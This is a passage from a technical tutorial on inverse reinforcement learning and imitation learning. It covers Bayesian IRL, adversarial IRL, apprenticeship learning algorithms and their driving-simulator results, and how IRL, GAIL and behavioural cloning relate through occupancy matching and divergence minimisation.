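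Planning takes the most computation. Dai and Du point out that every gradient step requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. This is manageable with a table of states and a known transition model, but much harder for a robot with cameras. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a 2025 paper, first estimates the expert's policy and then finds the reward by solving a linear equation, once a normalisation has fixed which of the equivalent rewards to return. The first stage is in effect behavioural cloning, so errors in the cloned policy carry over into the reward.

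The reward can be a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, with the gradient of the network's output replacing φ in the formula. The maximum entropy argument then no longer applies, though Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Bayesian IRL

The linear programme and maximum-entropy IRL each return a single reward. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over rewards. It starts with a prior p(r), which describes how plausible each reward is before any demonstrations, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

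p(r | demonstrations) ∝ p(r) × p(demonstrations | r).

The second factor requires a model of how the expert chooses actions. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) use the softmax rule, under which the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Here Q* is the Q-function of the optimal policy and α is the inverse temperature.

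With α = 1 and a prior that treats every value of c − m as equally plausible, the 100 drives in the road example put c − m between about 0.9 and 1.9 with 95 per cent probability. With only ten drives, eight to the left and two to the right, the range would be about 0.1 to 3.5. Maximum likelihood gives 1.386 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the second estimate is much less certain. A learner could use the width of the range to decide how cautiously to act, or when to ask for another demonstration.

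Bayesian IRL can also use other models of the expert. Bajgar and colleagues mention one in which the expert acts rationally apart from occasional deviations, and others that build in specific kinds of irrationality. The first would suit a driver who sometimes takes the wrong turn by accident. It would also leave the size of the driver's preference much less certain, because the number of correct turns would mostly reflect how often the driver makes mistakes. The user still has to choose a model, or put a prior over several, and the demonstrations alone may not be enough to tell which is right.

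Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation because of the sampling. In all but the simplest problems, the updated distribution has no formula, so the computer draws rewards from it by a long random search. At each step, the original algorithm proposed a reward, solved the planning problem to find Q*, calculated how well the reward fitted the demonstrations, and accepted or rejected it. It could need thousands of steps. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

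ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, runs the calculation in the other direction. It proposes Q-values and works out the reward that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action that the Q-values favour in the next state. Going from a reward to Q-values means solving a planning problem, but going from Q-values to a reward takes only subtraction and averaging. The calculation also has a gradient, which guides the search towards plausible values. ValueWalk scaled better than the original algorithm on problems with discrete states. On control tasks with continuous states it also imitated the expert better than AVRIL, an earlier method that gains speed by approximating the distribution.

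### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL is meant for problems that are too large for exact planning and have no known transition model. One predecessor, guided cost learning, keeps the maximum-entropy gradient but estimates the learner's feature totals from sample trajectories. A policy generates these trajectories, and the algorithm reweights them to correct for the difference between that policy and the one the current reward implies. After each change to the reward, the policy needs only a few steps of reinforcement learning, not a full solution.

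Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a further idea from generative adversarial networks. These train two models against each other, with one producing samples and the other, the discriminator, estimating the probability that a sample is real. In adversarial IRL the samples are pairs of state and action, and the real ones are the expert's. The discriminator has the form

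D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the function to learn. In each round the learner runs its policy, trains D to tell its own pairs from the expert's, and then improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. Substituting the formula for D shows that this reward equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The learner is therefore maximising f plus a bonus for randomness, just as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

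If training succeeds, the learner's policy matches the expert's policy π_E and D is ½ everywhere, which requires f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s). In the road example, f would be −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. These are the logarithms of the clone's probabilities, so the training has recovered nothing that cloning didn't already provide.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

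The function g depends only on the state and serves as the reward, while h accounts for the value of what comes later. On the coast road the driver has only one action, whose log-probability is 0, so g(coast road) + h(end) − h(coast road) = 0. The same holds on the motorway, so the difference in g between the two roads equals the difference in h. At the junction, the difference in h must equal the difference between the log-probabilities of the two turns, −0.22 − (−1.61), which is about 1.39, or ln 4. So g is higher for the coast road by ln 4, and the preference is assigned to the road instead of the turn, which is what a planner with a new map would need.

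Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the expert's reward up to a constant if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, the true reward depends only on the state, and the transitions link the states in a way that lets the method separate g from h. The expert must also be soft-optimal, as in the maximum-entropy methods.

Adversarial IRL needs no transition model, but it needs an environment where the learner can keep trying out its policy, and it has to train two models that depend on each other. An earlier proposal used a discriminator that classified whole trajectories. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, that method learned very poorly because its estimates varied too much between batches, and classifying single state-action pairs worked far better.

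Good behaviour from an IRL system is weak evidence that it has found a good reward. Gleave and Toyer describe a common implementation flaw. A simulated episode often ends when the robot falls over, and the software then treats all later rewards as zero. If the reward network can output only positive values, the robot learns to stay upright whatever the demonstrations showed. In Hopper, a standard simulated hopping task, a fixed positive reward at every step is enough to produce seemingly competent movement. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend comparing IRL algorithms on tasks where every episode has the same length.

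## The case for matching the expert's results by apprenticeship learning

Apprenticeship learning builds on the possibility that an IRL system can act well without recovering the expert's true reward, which may be all a learner needs if its only goal is to act well. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and showed that a policy with the same feature totals as the expert earns the same reward, whatever the weights are.

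### Feature expectations

Let φ(s) be a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 that describe state s, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. The true reward is R(s) = w*·φ(s), where w* is a list of k weights that the learner doesn't know. In symbols, the feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

Adding up weighted features over time gives the same result as weighting their totals, so the expected total reward is V(π) = w*·μ(π). The road example can use a single feature that is 1 on the coast road and 0 everywhere else. Its expectation is 1 for a policy that always turns left, 0 for one that always turns right, and 0.8 for the driver.

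Now suppose that the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, which are μ_E. This means that ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The difference in value is then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The last step assumes that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the length of w* is also at most 1. If the weights could be twice as large, the gap could be 2ε. The argument works for every w* within the limit, so the learner doesn't need to know the expert's weights. The argument also doesn't require the expert to be optimal.

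A learner can match the expert's features without copying the expert's actions. Suppose two roads ran along the coast and the driver used only the upper one. A learner that took the lower one on 80 per cent of its drives would match the driver's feature expectations exactly, although a behavioural clone would never take it. Maximum-entropy IRL also matches feature totals, but picks the most random policy that does so.

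### The max-margin algorithm

With |S| states and |A| actions there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, far too many to check one by one. But a planner can find the best policy for any given reward, so Abbeel and Ng search by giving the planner one reward after another. Their max-margin algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations, either from the transition probabilities or by averaging over simulated runs.
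2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it and its feature expectations to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is an IRL step, since it looks for a reward under which the expert does better than the policies on the list. It resembles the trajectory-based algorithm of Ng and Russell, but the limit on the length of w makes it a quadratic programme instead of a linear one. Geometrically, the expert and the policies on the list are points, and w is perpendicular to the plane that separates the expert from the policies with the widest gap. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, find this plane, so existing software can solve this step. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) uses the same idea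 with an approximate solver.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list is at most ε worse than the expert. Which one depends on the true weights, which are still unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and choose an acceptable one. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random before each run and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by their probabilities. A second quadratic programme finds the probabilities that bring this average closest to the expert's feature expectations, and at most k + 1 policies need a positive probability.

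### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm needs no quadratic programme. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) restates it in a form that builds the mixture as it runs. Let μ̄ be the feature expectations of the current mixture.

1. Start with any single policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
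3. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ, and compute its feature expectations μ.
4. Move μ̄ along the line towards μ, to the point nearest μ_E. This is a fraction α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄)/‖μ − μ̄‖² of the way. Give the new policy probability α in the mixture, multiply the other probabilities by 1 − α, and return to step 2.

In the road example, suppose the learner starts with "always right", so μ̄ = 0. The first weight is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The best policy for a reward of 0.8 on the coast road is "always left", with μ = 1. The fraction α is 1 × 0.8/1² = 0.8, so the mixture uses "always left" with probability 0.8 and "always right" with probability 0.2. Its feature expectation is 0.8, the same as the driver's. The new weight is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the algorithm stops.

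The learner has matched the driver exactly, but its final reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The earlier weight of 0.8 doesn't show what the driver wants either, because its sign depends on the policy the learner started with. If the learner had started with "always left", the first weight would have been 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, a penalty for taking the coast road. The next policy would then have been "always right", and the final mixture would have been the same.

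Zahavy and colleagues explain why the weights behave like this. The projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is half the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, and the set contains all the feature expectations that mixtures of policies can reach. The vector w is the direction in which that distance falls fastest. It corrects the current mixture and shrinks to zero as the mixture's feature expectations approach the expert's.

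The max-margin algorithm can also end with zero weights. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this may happen when the expert is suboptimal, because there may be no reward under which the expert beats every other policy. For example, once the list contains both "always left" and "always right", no non-zero weight gives an 80/20 driver a higher score than both. Someone who wants a policy can treat zero weights as a sign that the algorithm has finished. Someone who wants a reward can use maximum margin planning, which allows margin violations with a penalty and requires wider margins over policies that differ more from the expert's. It can return informative weights even when the demonstrations are imperfect.

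A mixture that draws a policy before each run may be awkward to use or describe. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to turn it into an ordinary policy with the same expected reward. The method averages the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture and recovers a policy from the average. In the road example, the resulting policy turns left with probability 0.8, the same as the clone's. Apprenticeship learning and behavioural cloning agree here because there is only one choice and the feature records it.

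### Rounds and demonstrations needed

Both algorithms stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

The new policy in each round is the best one for the reward defined by w, so it scores at least as well as the expert under that reward. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least as far along w as the expert's, and moving the mixture towards them brings it closer to the expert's. As long as the distance between the mixture and the expert is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √(k/(k + (1−γ)²ε²)).

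This factor is very close to 1. With 64 features and ε set to a tenth of the largest total a feature can have, 1/(1 − γ), the bound allows about 56,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a planning problem. In practice far fewer seem to be enough, and Abbeel and Ng used 30 in their driving experiments. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm from the bound. They also added "away steps", which take probability away from policies that were added to the mixture early and are no longer useful. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), although the constant depends on the shape of the set of reachable feature expectations. In a small gridworld and a driving simulator, away steps brought the learner closer to the expert in the same number of rounds.

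The learner also has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that

m ≥ (2k/(ε(1−γ))²) log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same numbers and δ = 0.05, this is about 100,000. The bound is again cautious, but it doesn't contain the number of states or any measure of how complicated the expert's policy is. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues for cloning contains log |Π|, which is about 22,700 for a table that covers 16,384 states with four actions each. However, halving the error in Abbeel and Ng's bound takes four times as many demonstrations, while for cloning a deterministic expert it takes only twice as many. Apprenticeship learning therefore has the advantage when the features are few and the policy is complicated, and loses some of it when the learner has to be very precise.

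### Tests in a gridworld and a driving simulator

Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and used one feature per region. Each region had a 10 per cent chance of containing a reward. The learner could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction instead. The expert followed the optimal policy.

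A gridworld experiment compared apprenticeship learning with three simple ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region of the grid, either choosing actions as often as the expert had chosen them there or always taking the expert's most frequent action. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the cell-by-cell method needed. The region-based methods did better than the cell-by-cell method at first but never reached the expert's level, because the best action often varies within a region. Telling the learner which regions contained rewards, but not how large the rewards were, further reduced the number of demonstrations it needed.

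The test favoured apprenticeship learning in several ways. The learner had the exact transition probabilities and an exact planner, neither of which the copiers used, and its features matched the regions that determined the reward. Abbeel and Ng also scored the learner by the best policy on its list, which a user without the true reward would have to pick out by eye. A neural network trained by cloning would probably have generalised better between cells than these copiers. But the result shows how many fewer demonstrations a learner can need if it already has a good model of the environment.

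The driving simulator had no true reward. The car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. There were 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection.

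| Driving style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
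| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learner reproduced all five styles, though not in every detail. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, and the learner spent 32 per cent. The weights mostly made sense, with a value near zero for the driver who ignored other cars, although the theory doesn't guarantee sensible weights. Abbeel and Ng didn't report a comparison with cloning on this task, but they noted that replaying the expert's trajectory would fail because the traffic is different each time.

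### Doing better than the expert

The inequality behind the method means that a learner that matches the expert can't do much worse than the expert, but it also can't do much better. Syed and Schapire raised this objection in 2007 in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They proposed also telling the learner whether each feature is good or bad, which designers often know. For example, a designer may know that collisions are bad without knowing exactly how heavily to penalize them.

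Syed and Schapire therefore define every feature so that more of it is better, and assume that the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner then plays a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst in comparison with the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max_π min_w [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ].

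The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. So v* is the largest lead the learner can have on every feature at once. It is never negative, because the learner can always choose the expert's policy, which gives a lead of zero.

If "on the coast road" is assumed to be a good feature in the road example, its weight must be 1. Always turning left gives a lead of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so v* is 0.2 and the learner never takes the motorway. This treats the driver's 20 right turns as mistakes. If the driver actually dislikes the coast road, the learner does worse than the driver. A designer who isn't sure whether the feature is good can include both the feature and its negative. A learner that turns left with probability p then has leads of p − 0.8 and 0.8 − p. The smaller lead is largest when p = 0.8, where both are zero, so v* is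 zero and the learner matches the driver again.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), works as follows:

1. Give each of the k features the weight 1/k.
2. Find the best policy for the reward with these weights.
3. Compare its feature expectations with the expert's. Reduce the weights of the features on which it leads in comparison with those on which it lags, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
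4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then return a mixture that uses each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

In step 3, the algorithm multiplies each weight by β raised to the power of the policy's lead on that feature, after some rescaling, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)). If one policy is fast but hits other cars, the weight on avoiding collisions rises and the next policy takes more care. The final mixture satisfies

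V(mixture) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε,

with no upper limit. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. For 64 features these are about 4 and 270, although the constants also differ.

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a similar driving simulator, using features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The fast expert didn't care about collisions, and the bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

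| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

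With no expert, MWAL sets μ_E to zero and looks for the policy whose lowest feature total is as high as possible. It reached the same result from the bad expert, so those demonstrations added nothing to the information in the features. The fast expert made MWAL less safe, because the learner has to be at least as fast as the expert and so has less room to avoid cars. MWAL improves on matching when the designer's judgement of the features is better than the expert's driving. It would be unsuitable for reproducing Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver.

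Syed, Bowling and Schapire later replaced the repeated planning with a single linear programme. It chooses an occupancy measure and a number B to maximise B, on condition that the learner's value on every feature exceeds the expert's by at least B and that the visits to each state match the arrivals. In their experiments, the programme ran up to a hundred times faster than MWAL. It uses no reward weights, so apprenticeship learning can skip the IRL step.

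Matching the expert's results is harder when the transition probabilities are unknown. Syed and Schapire sketch a version of MWAL that estimates them from the demonstrations and treats any action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end. The number of demonstrations its guarantee requires grows with the cube of the number of states. Most of the reduction in demonstrations in the gridworld therefore depends on having a model or simulator from another source.

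Ranking the demonstrations is another way to avoid copying a poor expert. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) uses "apprenticeship learning" for methods that learn only from recorded data, which are needed in hospitals and classrooms because trial and error would be unsafe or impractical there. Adding poor demonstrations improved the results when they were ranked but made the learned policies worse when they weren't. In a classroom trial, students taught with a policy learned from a fairly small set of demonstrations did better on the final test than students taught with an expert-designed system that didn't adapt to them.

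### When the features are wrong

The guarantee depends on the units in which the learner measures the features. Dividing a feature by 100 multiplies its true weight by 100, so a gap of ε in the feature expectations could then reduce the reward by up to 100ε. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argued that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore assumes that the learner knows the correct scale of every feature. They tested the max-margin algorithm on a 10 by 10 grid with five features. Its average error was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 with linearly transformed features and 0.247 with added random noise. Their own method adjusts a reward until the resulting policy imitates the expert's actions, and its best version had errors below 0.02 in all three cases. But they measured error by how far the learner's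 action probabilities differed from the expert's, and apprenticeship learning doesn't try to match those.

The true reward may also depend on something the features leave out. If the best weighted sum of the features is wrong by at most e in any state, the missing part can change the value of each policy by at most e/(1 − γ), so the gap between learner and expert grows by at most 2e/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng describe this as a graceful loss of performance. But with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state can widen the gap by 2 units of reward out of a maximum of 100, and an error of 0.5 can widen it by the full 100, so the guarantee no longer rules out any result.

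*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example of how bad the result can be. Five cells in a row have rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner starts in a random cell. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. The expert moves right and then goes back and forth between the last two cells. A learner that moves left and goes back and forth between the first two spends just as much time in the middle on average, so it matches the expert's feature expectations perfectly, but its total reward is the expert's with the sign reversed. A behavioural clone that could tell the cells apart would have moved right like the expert.

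Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the teaching risk, ρ. If the true weights form a vector of length 1, ρ is the length of the part that the learner's features don't capture. When the learner matches the expert exactly on the features it has, the gap in true reward is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature expectations. In the row of cells, ρ is 1, the highest possible value. An expert who can't give the learner more features may do better to demonstrate a worse policy. Moving to the middle and then alternating between the third and fourth cells earns less reward than the best policy, but the worst policy that would match it loses less than the worst policy that would match the best one.

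Adding features reduces the risk but requires more data. If each state-action pair has its own feature, a weighted sum can represent any reward and the feature expectations become the occupancy measure, so apprenticeship learning becomes a case of occupancy matching. The 128 by 128 gridworld would then have 65,536 features instead of 64. For the accuracy used earlier, Abbeel and Ng's bound would rise from about 100,000 demonstrations to about 190 million.

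## Are the three solving the same optimisation problem?

In the road example, behavioural cloning, maximum-entropy IRL and the projection algorithm all produce a driver who turns left 80 per cent of the time. Perhaps the three families solve one problem in different notation. Dai and Du take roughly this view in their tutorial, where both IRL and imitation learning fit an energy to expert demonstrations. The energy is a score that is low for likely actions or trajectories. The opposing view is that the families differ in kind because they return different outputs. Osa and colleagues write that generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon derived from IRL, doesn't fully count as IRL because it doesn't recover the reward function.

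Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test for whether two minimisation problems are the same. The candidates in one must map one-to-one to the candidates in the other, and the loss in one must be an increasing function of the loss in the other. The best candidates in one problem then map to the best in the other. Whether cloning and IRL pass this test depends on which policies and rewards the learner may choose from, whether outcomes involve chance, and how much data there is.

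### IRL as occupancy matching

Ho and Ermon worked out which policy a learner ends up with if it runs maximum causal entropy IRL and then runs reinforcement learning on the result. They allowed any reward function at all, but added a penalty ψ(r), a convex function that makes some rewards more costly to choose than others. With rewards in place of their costs, IRL looks for the r that minimises

ψ(r) + max_π [ H(π) + Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) ] − Σ ρ_E(s, a) r(s, a).

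Here H(π) is the causal entropy, and ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. The bracket is the highest sum of reward and entropy that any policy can reach, so the learner chooses a reward under which the expert falls short of the best policy by as little as possible. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Replace policies with occupancy measures, which correspond to them one to one. The problem becomes a minimum over r of a maximum over ρ of H(ρ) + Σ (ρ − ρ_E) r + ψ(r).
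2. Swap the minimum and the maximum. The minimax theorem allows this because the expression is concave in ρ and convex in r, and the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact.
3. Solve for r with ρ held fixed. The lowest value of ψ(r) − Σ (ρ_E − ρ) r is −ψ*(ρ_E − ρ), where ψ*(x) = max_r [ Σ x r − ψ(r) ] is the convex conjugate of ψ.
4. Maximise what remains, H(ρ) − ψ*(ρ_E − ρ), over ρ. The entropy is strictly concave, so only one ρ is best for the recovered reward, and reinforcement learning finds that same ρ.

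The final policy is therefore the one that minimises

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π).

Choosing a penalty on rewards amounts to choosing how to measure the gap between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. An algorithm that only has to produce a policy can therefore minimise that gap directly, without recovering a reward.

If ψ is constant, so that it penalises all rewards equally, ψ* is zero when the two occupancy measures are equal and infinite otherwise. The learner must then match the expert exactly, which in the road example means turning left with probability 0.8. The rewards act as Lagrange multipliers for this constraint, and the loop in maximum-entropy IRL adjusts them until the learner's visits equal the expert's.

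Exact matching is a poor goal in a large environment with limited data. Most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, so their recorded occupancy is zero, and a learner that matched the data exactly could never visit them. Ho and Ermon therefore looked for penalties that allow some mismatch.

### Which penalty gives which method

| Penalty ψ on the reward | Gap that the policy minimises | Method |
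|---|---|---|
| Constant | None allowed: exact match | Maximum causal entropy IRL with unrestricted rewards |
| Zero for weighted sums of features whose weights have length at most 1, infinite for other rewards | Distance between feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning |
| Zero if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, infinite for other rewards | Largest shortfall on any one feature | Syed and Schapire's MWAL |
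| Average over the expert's pairs of r − log(1 − e^(−r)), for positive r | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures | GAIL |

The apprenticeship rows use an indicator function, which is zero for rewards inside a chosen class and infinite outside it. The conjugate is then the learner's largest shortfall against the expert under any reward in the class, which is what apprenticeship learning minimises. The original algorithms had no entropy term, so Ho and Ermon recover them by scaling up the allowed rewards until the entropy term is negligible.

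In the road example, if the only feature marks the coast road and its weight must lie between −1 and 1, the learner with the entropy term turns left with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, rather than the driver's 0.8. Matching the driver exactly takes a weight of ln 4, or 1.386, so the match is exact only if the limit is at least that large. Under the MWAL penalty the single weight has to be positive, so enlarging the rewards moves the learner's probability of turning left past 0.8 and towards 1. Apprenticeship learning is therefore IRL followed by reinforcement learning, but with a class of rewards that may not contain one that explains the expert.

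GAIL drops the restriction to chosen features. Its penalty allows any positive reward and becomes severe when the reward on the expert's own pairs is close to zero. The conjugate of this penalty is, up to a constant, the best score that a classifier can achieve at telling the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. That score in turn gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ̄) + KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ̄),

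where ρ̄ is the average of the two occupancy measures and KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if P and Q are equal. The algorithm alternates between training a classifier and improving the policy, as adversarial IRL does. Here D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner, and the policy's reward is −log D(s, a).

Suppose that the learner in the road example starts by turning left half the time. An ideal classifier gives each pair on the coast route a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.38 of being the learner's, and each pair on the motorway route 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. Coast pairs therefore earn a reward of 0.96 and motorway pairs 0.34, so the learner turns left more often. Once it turns left 80 per cent of the time, its choices match the demonstrations, D is ½ everywhere, and every pair earns 0.69. This final reward gives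 a planner no basis for preferring either road. Osa and colleagues make this point about GAIL.

GAIL worked well as a way of producing behaviour. Ho and Ermon compared it with cloning and two apprenticeship algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never passed 60 per cent. The apprenticeship algorithms did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged walker, probably because linear features described its movements badly. GAIL generally needed fewer demonstrations than cloning, although cloning needed fewer on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as it took to train the expert on the true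 reward.

The derivation is still in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, first describes GAIL as IRL followed by reinforcement learning, then as occupancy matching.

### Which divergence, and over which states

Behavioural cloning doesn't appear in the table of penalties, but it also minimises a divergence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents GAIL and adversarial IRL as one method that matches occupancy measures using different divergences. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) expresses both cloning and the adversarial methods as divergence minimisation. The last row below follows from Ho and Ermon's analysis.

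| Method | What it compares | States it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Action probabilities, by forward KL | The expert's |
| DAgger | Action probabilities, by forward KL | Those from all rounds so far |
| Adversarial IRL | Occupancy measures, by reverse KL | The learner's |
| GAIL | Occupancy measures, by Jensen–Shannon | Both |
| FAIRL | Occupancy measures, by forward KL | The expert's |
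| Apprenticeship learning | Feature expectations, by distance or largest shortfall | Both |

Forward KL puts the expert first, KL(expert ‖ learner), and reverse KL puts the learner first. Every divergence in the table is zero when the learner matches the expert, so the choice of divergence matters only when the learner can't match the expert. Suppose the learner is a driver whose only options are "always left" and "always right". Forward KL is infinite for both, since each gives zero probability to a turn the expert made. Reverse KL is 0.22 for "always left" and 1.61 for "always right", and Jensen–Shannon is 0.15 and 0.85, so minimising either one selects "always left", the expert's more common turn.

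Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* for using reverse KL when the expert has several good ways of doing a task. They write that imitating one of these ways is often enough, whereas cloning and GAIL often blend them, like a driver who steers between two roads. They also classify DAgger differently, under total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. A method's classification can depend on which version of its loss one analyses.

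The table suggests two possible reasons why adversarial methods often beat cloning when demonstrations are few. Adversarial methods compare states as well as actions, and they use divergences that favour the expert's most common behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to test these explanations separately. It changes only the reward formula of adversarial IRL, so that the method minimises forward KL, as cloning does, but over states and actions together.

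Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated walking and running tasks. On Ant with four demonstrations, cloning scored 82, adversarial IRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. With 32 demonstrations, they scored 147, 5,984 and 6,365, while DAgger, which trains on expert actions for the states the learner visits, scored 6,978. FAIRL and cloning use the same direction of the KL divergence, so the direction can't explain the gap between them. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from matching the expert's states.

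That conclusion is a little too strong. FAIRL also practises in the environment, which cloning never does, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra access. The demonstrations also included only every twentieth step, while Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning applies to complete ones. The cloned policy for a two-legged walker scored 1,804 with four demonstrations but only 726 with 32, which suggests that the cloning runs were unreliable.

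Cloning also matches states indirectly. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by all the action and transition probabilities along the way. When one divides the expert's probability for a trajectory by the learner's, the starting and transition probabilities cancel, and only the action probabilities remain. The KL divergence between whole trajectories is therefore

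KL(expert's trajectories ‖ learner's trajectories) = Σₜ E_expert[ KL(π_E(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ)) ],

which is the log loss of cloning minus a constant, so driving that loss to its minimum matches the states as well.

### Cloning as IRL with log-policy rewards

Theorem 3.1 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour makes this resemblance an equality for cloning and entropy-regularised IRL, in tasks of fixed length without discounting. Let J*(r) be the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy can reach under the reward r, where the entropy is multiplied by a temperature β. The IRL loss on one trajectory is J*(r) minus the trajectory's total reward. The maximum-likelihood loss is −Σ log π_r(aₜ | sₜ), where π_r is the soft-optimal policy for r.

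The link between them is the return decomposition. A soft-optimal policy satisfies

β log π_r(a | s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the soft value and s′ is the next state. Adding this up along a trajectory, most of the values cancel, because the value of each state appears once as an outcome and once as a starting point. What remains is

−β Σ log π_r(aₜ | sₜ) = J*(r) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + luck.

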